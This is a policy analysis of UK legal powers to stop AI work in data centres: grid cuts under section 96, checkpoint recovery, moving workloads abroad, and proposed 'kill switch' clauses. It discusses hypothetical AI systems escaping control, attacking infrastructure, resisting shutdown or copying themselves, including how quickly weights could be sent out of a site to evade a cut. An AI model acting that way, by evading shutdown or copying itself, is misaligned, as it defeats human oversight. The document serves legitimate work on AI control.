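Some developers save less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined training on 504 chips, with progress saved every 2.2 hours during the main stage. Across 23 abnormal stops, the average loss was just under an hour, and the worst losses were two to three hours. Newer systems such as *TierCheck* (2026) can take a snapshot at every step of training and recover in seconds, which helps most when one server fails. If the whole building loses power, anything held only in memory is lost, and the run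 has to restart from the last copy on disk.

Restarting is also fairly quick. In a test on 64 machines, *PHOENIX* (2026) put an ordinary restart at 150 seconds, plus the time to repeat lost work. Larger clusters take longer, partly because the chips have to reconnect to each other. *FFTrainer* cites a case where reconnecting 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds.

The damage to the run therefore depends almost entirely on how long the chips stay off. A three-day cut would delay a run by about three days, unless the developer moved the run elsewhere. Restarting the data centre can add some time. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop in the Netherlands led to a cooling failure and an outage of almost 15 hours for some services, according to Google Cloud (2026).

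To move the run, the developer would need a checkpoint outside the building. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might be around 14 terabytes, which would take about 20 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second. A careful developer would already have copies elsewhere, and a site running on diesel would have plenty of time to send one.

Finding somewhere to continue would be harder. The developer would need thousands of free chips in one place, preferably of the kind it was already using, since moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's can mean rewriting and retesting software. A big lab could clear space in its own clusters within days, perhaps hours, but a start-up might wait weeks for a cloud company to find room. The cost of electricity would be less of an obstacle. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering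 a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States.

### Moving services to other countries

Services for users are easier to move than training runs, because many data centres already hold copies of the same model. When a British site goes offline, the company's software can send requests to data centres in Dublin or Virginia instead. The distance adds perhaps a tenth of a second, which a user waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice.

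British organisations already rely on servers abroad, sometimes without realising it. When an Amazon data centre region on the American east coast failed, customers of Lloyds and Halifax could not use some services and the tax authority's website went down, as BusinessCloud reported.

Spare capacity is the main limit on moving work elsewhere. Google's London region has three zones, designed so that the others can take over if one fails. After the power failure in October 2026, automatic switching began nine minutes after the computers went off. The extra work then filled the other two zones, so some customers who tried to move could not. Engineers gave priority to customers with reserved capacity. Google found no effect outside the London region and suggested on its status page, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), that customers try another zone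 or region.

Moving all the AI work now done in Britain would probably be manageable, since it is around 0.2% of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and could take on a lot of extra work without building anything. Moving 6 GW of work in 2030 would be harder. Cloud companies do not keep that much expensive equipment idle, so users would probably get slower answers and stricter usage limits for weeks.

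Contracts and data rules would make it harder for some customers to move their processing abroad. British data protection law generally allows personal data to go abroad with suitable safeguards, and it treats EU countries as safe destinations. But customers whose contracts require processing in the United Kingdom may lose the service entirely, unless they have agreed an exception in advance. A cut could therefore do more harm to an NHS trust that restricted where its data could go than to an AI company without such restrictions.

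### Harm to other customers

Cutting power to a site used only for AI would affect few other users, but much of Britain's AI computing probably shares buildings with other work. AI uses about a sixth of the electricity that British data centres consume. If that were also the share in an average 12 MW building, a minister would have to turn off 10 MW of other computing to stop 2 MW of AI, which is roughly 800 modern chips. The operator could switch off only the AI racks, but section 96 does not normally let the minister order a data centre to do that.

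Google's October outage is a good guide to the consequences of a deliberate cut, because it began in much the same way. An underground cable outside the site failed at 06:53 on 20 October. One of the two main feeds was already disconnected for repairs, and a misconfigured controller wrongly detected a healthy supply and never started the generators. The batteries ran out at 07:00.

Power was back in the data halls by 08:20, after an 80-minute cut, but most customers' services were out for just over six hours, until 13:08. The sudden power loss had left many storage devices needing checks, and engineers held back other services to avoid losing data. A few databases were not back until the evening. Google's service for running customers' AI models had trouble along with the ordinary databases and websites.

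The digital bank Revolut reported problems with card payments and cash withdrawals, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. Users also reported faults at Lloyds, HSBC, NHS England and Royal Mail, but user reports are unreliable evidence, and Royal Mail said deliveries were unaffected. Three months before the outage, the UK had brought Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle under direct financial oversight because a failure at one of them could affect many firms at once.

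All this followed from losing one site for 80 minutes, when Google's engineers were free to restore power as fast as they could. A direction might keep a site off for days.

Health services could suffer badly in that time. Tarre (2026), in *NHS IT outages disrupt 274,620 patient interactions*, reports figures from NHS England and five large hospital trusts, though the number in the headline is a count of IT incidents. The global IT outage of July 2024 disrupted 12,528 patient interactions, and on the day of a ransomware attack on the pathology company Synnovis, the five trusts cancelled or moved 14,287 operations and appointments. Neither event was a power cut, and many hospital systems run on the hospitals' own computers, so the figures are better evidence of how much care depends on IT than of how much one data centre could disrupt.

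Tenants might not find out what was happening either. When part of Global Switch London 2, a large shared data centre, lost power in June 2026, one tenant was still waiting for an official explanation after its services were back. EXN's *Global Switch London 2* (2026) recorded the tenant's guess that both power feeds had failed on several floors. During a secret direction, a hospital's IT supplier could also have to guess the cause while deciding whether to wait or move its systems elsewhere.

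### When a cut could buy time

Cutting the power is useful when a developer refuses to stop its model or has lost control of it. A developer that wants to stop its model and still controls it can do so with a command, far more quickly and safely than a minister could through the grid. A cut does not require the developer's passwords, engineers or agreement. A network operator opens a switch, and the computers go off once their backup power runs out, whatever software they are running.

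Even a short stop could be valuable. If an AI system in a British building were attacking the grid, a few hours could be enough for engineers to disconnect vulnerable control systems. If the concern were a training run that also threatened electricity supplies, three days would let officials question the developer, examine the evidence and contact governments in countries where the developer had other chips. If the fears proved wrong, the developer would lose little, since the run could resume from its last checkpoint.

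A cut would work only if the site had little or no backup power and the dangerous work were hard to continue elsewhere. Both are possible, since a few sites have only batteries and a small developer may have nowhere else to go. But a site with two days of diesel would have that long to send the model abroad. The weights alone are much smaller than a full checkpoint. A trillion of them might take up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send in under half an hour. The minister would want to cut the internet connection at the same time, but section 96 does not cover telecoms companies.

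The power to issue directions may also matter more as AI sites grow. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, and Epoch AI put the largest training runs at 100 to 150 MW each and forecast that they would reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, S&P Global reports. At the lower end of the 2030 range, 6 GW of British sites could host one of the largest runs in the world if a single developer rented most of them and linked them. That is unlikely, but a 500 MW zone could still be an important part of a run.

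EPRI suggests that developers could spread a training run across several sites to get around local power shortages. In most such runs, all the sites have to stay synchronised, so losing a British site would halt the run everywhere until the developer restarted it without that site's chips. The pause might last minutes or hours if the developer had prepared for it, and much longer if not.

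## Proposals for a direct power to shut down data centres

In 2026, a group of MPs and peers tried to give ministers an express power to shut down data centres without going through the electricity companies. They tried to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, a government bill meant to protect essential services from cyberattacks. The government rejected the idea in September. But the Bill already included a power to give orders to data centres, and in some cases an order could have almost the same effect as a shutdown.

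### Which data centres the Bill covers

The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which came from EU law. The Regulations require operators of services such as electricity, water and transport to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The Bill extends these duties to data centres.

A data centre that sells its services to others comes under the rules if its rated IT load, the power available to its computers, is 1 MW or more. The threshold is 10 MW for a data centre that an organisation runs only for its own use. The average British site, at 12 MW, is above both thresholds. Isambard-AI, the country's largest public AI machine, draws less than 5 MW, so it could fall outside the rules if it counts as the University of Bristol's own facility.

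MPs questioned using size to decide which data centres the Bill should cover. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the Bill through committee, replied that capacity was a proxy for importance, and that the rules for critical suppliers would partly cover small sites that essential services depend on (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, later proposed an amendment letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size under the Bill if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

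### National-security directions

Unlike section 96, Part 4 of the Bill lets a minister give directions on national-security grounds. Under clause 43, the minister can give a direction only if they consider that a compromise of an organisation's computer systems, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. The direction must also be necessary and proportionate. It can require the organisation to do, or not to do, a particular thing. The Bill as introduced set the maximum fine for not complying at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

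The words "a particular thing" in clause 43 are wide enough to include switching off servers, although the clause does not mention shutting down a data centre. The operator's own systems must also be compromised or under threat, which is a harder condition to meet. The Bill's definition of a compromise includes unauthorised access to a system and "exploitation" of it, so an AI system that broke out of its permitted area and took over other servers in the building would probably qualify, but a company that deliberately trained a dangerous model on its own chips would not be compromising any system. In a rented hall, the servers belong to the tenant, and the landlord could argue that its own systems were working properly.

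In the summer, the government proposed widening Part 4. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported that the plans included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. Under the amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could order an essential service provider to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's products if those products created a risk to national security. This would apply whether or not the supplier was in Britain.

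These vendor directions could be useful against a model running abroad. If officials thought an AI model running in Texas was unsafe to have inside the control systems of British power companies, a minister could order the companies to disconnect it. The model would keep running but would lose its access to those systems. The order would not help if the model was attacking the companies from outside over the internet.

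Another amendment in the same list would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, use all the Part 4 powers. The change probably follows from the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July, which *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes. Orders to a data centre under the Bill and orders to the network operator under section 96 might therefore come from ministers in different departments.

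### Alex Sobel's clause

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), to propose a power aimed specifically at AI. The text is in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). Eleven other MPs backed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

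New clause 12 would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of one or more of the computer systems that the Bill protects.
- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
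- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

An AI system that was shutting down hospital computers across the country would meet this test even if it did not threaten power supplies. Under section 96, the minister would also have to show such a threat.

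But the clause is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Section 96 allows a minister to act on a forecast alone, whereas the clause's first condition requires a compromise that already exists. The clause also defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services, which excludes a model still in training or one that a company used only internally. Sobel's clause would therefore not have covered the dangerous training run, which section 96 covers only if the run threatens electricity supplies.

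The clause would not have created the power by itself either, because it provided only that regulations "may" confer it. A government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

If ministers made regulations, these would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to have equipment to comply with a shutdown order and a secure channel for receiving one, and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Section 96 does not require this kind of preparation, which may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because an operator that has never practised an emergency shutdown may well get it wrong.

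The clause makes it an offence to break the rules on preparing for a shutdown, but does not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. Officials could close premises and turn off systems if they reasonably believed that someone had committed the preparation offence or might be about to. An operator that had all the required equipment but refused to shut down might therefore not be covered, although the regulations could perhaps deal with that separately.

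ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause may be the first to define superintelligence in law. The clause describes AI that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability" only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament. A minister would not have to show that an AI system was superintelligent before shutting it down.

### The Commons debate

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026 along with about twenty others, on subjects from food supply to political parties. The Hansard transcript is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Before Sobel spoke, MPs had used the term "kill switch" several times when talking about foreign governments switching off British equipment. One cited Norway and Denmark, which discovered that someone could remotely disable hundreds of buses they had imported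 from China.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, noted that two American companies, Amazon and Microsoft, have 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market, by the competition regulator's estimate. She also reminded MPs that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In that case the government cut off users in other countries by giving an order to the developer, without interrupting any electricity supply.

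Sobel told MPs that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them, for example by setting cyber-security standards. A power to shut them down would follow the same logic.

The Commons did not add the clause. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists a version printed for the Lords the next day, and the proposal had reappeared among the Lords amendments by August.

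### The version in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron signed a revised clause. Lord Clement-Jones argued that the country needed a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The most important change in the Lords version was to cover AI companies as well as data centres. Anyone who makes an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to essential services, would be an "AI provider" and would have to prepare for a shutdown order. The definition does not require the company or its computers to be in Britain. A minister worried about a chatbot could order the company to shut it down, without first having to find the building it was running in, as Sobel's version would have required.

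The trigger is also wider, because the AI system may be widely deployed or "operating from data centres". That would cover a model used only inside a company, and perhaps one still in training. But the trigger would still require a compromise of a protected computer system, so a training run that might help someone make a biological weapon would probably not meet it either.

The Lords version sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for breaking the rules on preparation, but it too sets no penalty for disobeying the shutdown order itself.

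Kidron separately proposed "red lines" that would apply before certain AI products could go on sale in Britain. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, would have to confirm that the products could not, for example, resist being shut down, copy themselves dangerously or help build weapons for attacks on infrastructure. This could keep a dangerous product off the British market, but it would not stop a company from training one.

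### Why the government refused

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The government mainly argued that a shutdown in Britain does little if the model also runs elsewhere. Hale (2026) puts the argument more bluntly in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the rest of which specifies that the superintelligences would be American.

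The government has a good case on the figures, because Great Britain very probably has less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. A British minister could not stop a leading American model even by closing every data centre in the country.

A power to shut down British data centres could still serve more modest aims, even if it couldn't stop a model from running abroad. If an AI system running in a data centre in Hillingdon is attacking hospitals, shutting down that data centre could help even if copies of the same model are running harmlessly in Virginia. A smaller developer may have nowhere else to run its model. The power would also affect a much larger share of the world's AI if the government gets the 6 GW of AI data centres it wants by 2030.

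Supporters of a shutdown power can accept that Britain cannot act alone. One supporter of ControlAI's campaign told Fortune (2026) that global regulation would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal". Fortune also reported that members of both main American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. An American power would cover far more computing than a British one. If several countries had such powers, a developer would find it harder to avoid one country's order by moving its work to another.

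Industry critics had different objections. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the other half as British companies' reliance on foreign technology, which a shutdown power would not change. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* accepts that the political motive is clear but doubts that the proposal is as simple as the term "kill switch" suggests. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model in a British data centre would have good reason to ask what would happen to its payments if a minister turned the model off.

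### Whether ministers already have such a power

Sobel made his case in "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch", published on ControlAI's website. He assumes that ministers have no such power now. That is correct if he means a standing power to order a data centre to shut down because its AI is dangerous, since no Act gives them one.

Ministers already have powers that cover some of the emergencies Sobel had in mind, so it would be too strong to say that they could do nothing. Section 96 of the Electricity Act would let a minister have a data centre's power cut off in an AI emergency that threatened electricity supplies, and the Energy Act 1976 and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could cover some other cases. These powers leave gaps, especially where the danger has nothing to do with energy and there is still time for Parliament to act.

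Ministers do not appear to have mentioned section 96, or any other electricity law, when they rejected the proposal. Citing one would have been awkward, because if a British shutdown is pointless when AI runs abroad, so is cutting off the electricity. They could have argued more convincingly that clause 43 of their Bill might allow some shutdowns, but they do not seem to have done so.

### The government's alternative

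A month after the refusal, the government acknowledged the kind of emergency that the supporters were worried about. Narayan, by then minister for AI, told MPs on 12 October that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised to set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving such agents, to improve the government's cyber defences, and to look again at what the Bill could do for essential services.

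The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials find out how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations would set out the detail after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

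The clause appears to cover investigation and prevention, not shutdown. It would still help with a shutdown, because a minister would need the kind of evidence an investigation produces before cutting off a data centre. The clause also partly conflicts with the September refusal, in which the government argued that a British shutdown power could not reach AI abroad. Five weeks later, it was asking Parliament for powers over AI companies abroad. However, inspecting a foreign company is easier than stopping it, since a company that wants to sell in Britain has a reason to cooperate.

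The Bill was still before Parliament in late October, probably near the end of its passage through the Lords, and it does not appear to have become law by early December. Peers could still press for a shutdown power, but the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his call for countries to unite behind that principle. He hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks, among other things. Keeping control of AI would seem to include being able to turn it off, so the principle may make the September refusal harder to maintain. For now the principle is a diplomatic aim and gives ministers no new legal power.

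### A direct order compared with a power cut

The Lords version is the stronger of the two proposals, so it is the fairer one to compare with section 96. The table shows the Lords version as it would work once ministers had made the regulations it depends on.

| | Last-resort power, Lords version | Section 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The data centre or the AI company | Usually the network operator or NESO |
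| Trigger | An AI-related compromise of protected computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk | A civil emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies, or a need to protect the industry's sites |
| Speed | Perhaps minutes, if the operator is prepared and willing | Time to consult and switch, then as long as the backup power lasts |
| Backup generators | No obstacle, because the order covers the computers | Can keep a site running for days, or indefinitely on gas |
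| Harm to others | Can be limited to one AI system | Affects everyone in the building and sometimes the neighbours |
| Accountability | Report to Parliament within seven days, and a debate | Copy to Parliament unless the minister withholds it |

The direct order is better in most rows of the table. Its advantage is largest in buildings with many tenants, because tenants not involved in the emergency could keep working.

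The Lords version would also require more openness. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within a week, with no exception for national security. Ministers would probably object, since a report explaining how an AI system got into a power station's controls could help future attackers. If officials stepped in to close premises or turn off systems, the company could ask the High Court for relief, and the court could order compensation, which section 96 does not provide.

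Using the Electricity Act still has the advantage of not depending on the data centre's operator. A direct order to shut down works quickly if the operator obeys. But an operator that had lost control of its AI system might be unable to obey, and one that thought the minister was wrong might delay while it challenged the order in court. The minister could then send officials to the data centre, but they would need to get in and find the right machines among thousands.

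A minister with both powers would probably first order the data centre to stop the AI system and have a network operator stand by. If the system was still running an hour later, the minister could direct the network operator to cut the grid supply, provided the emergency also met the section 96 test. The officials at the site could then concentrate on the generators.
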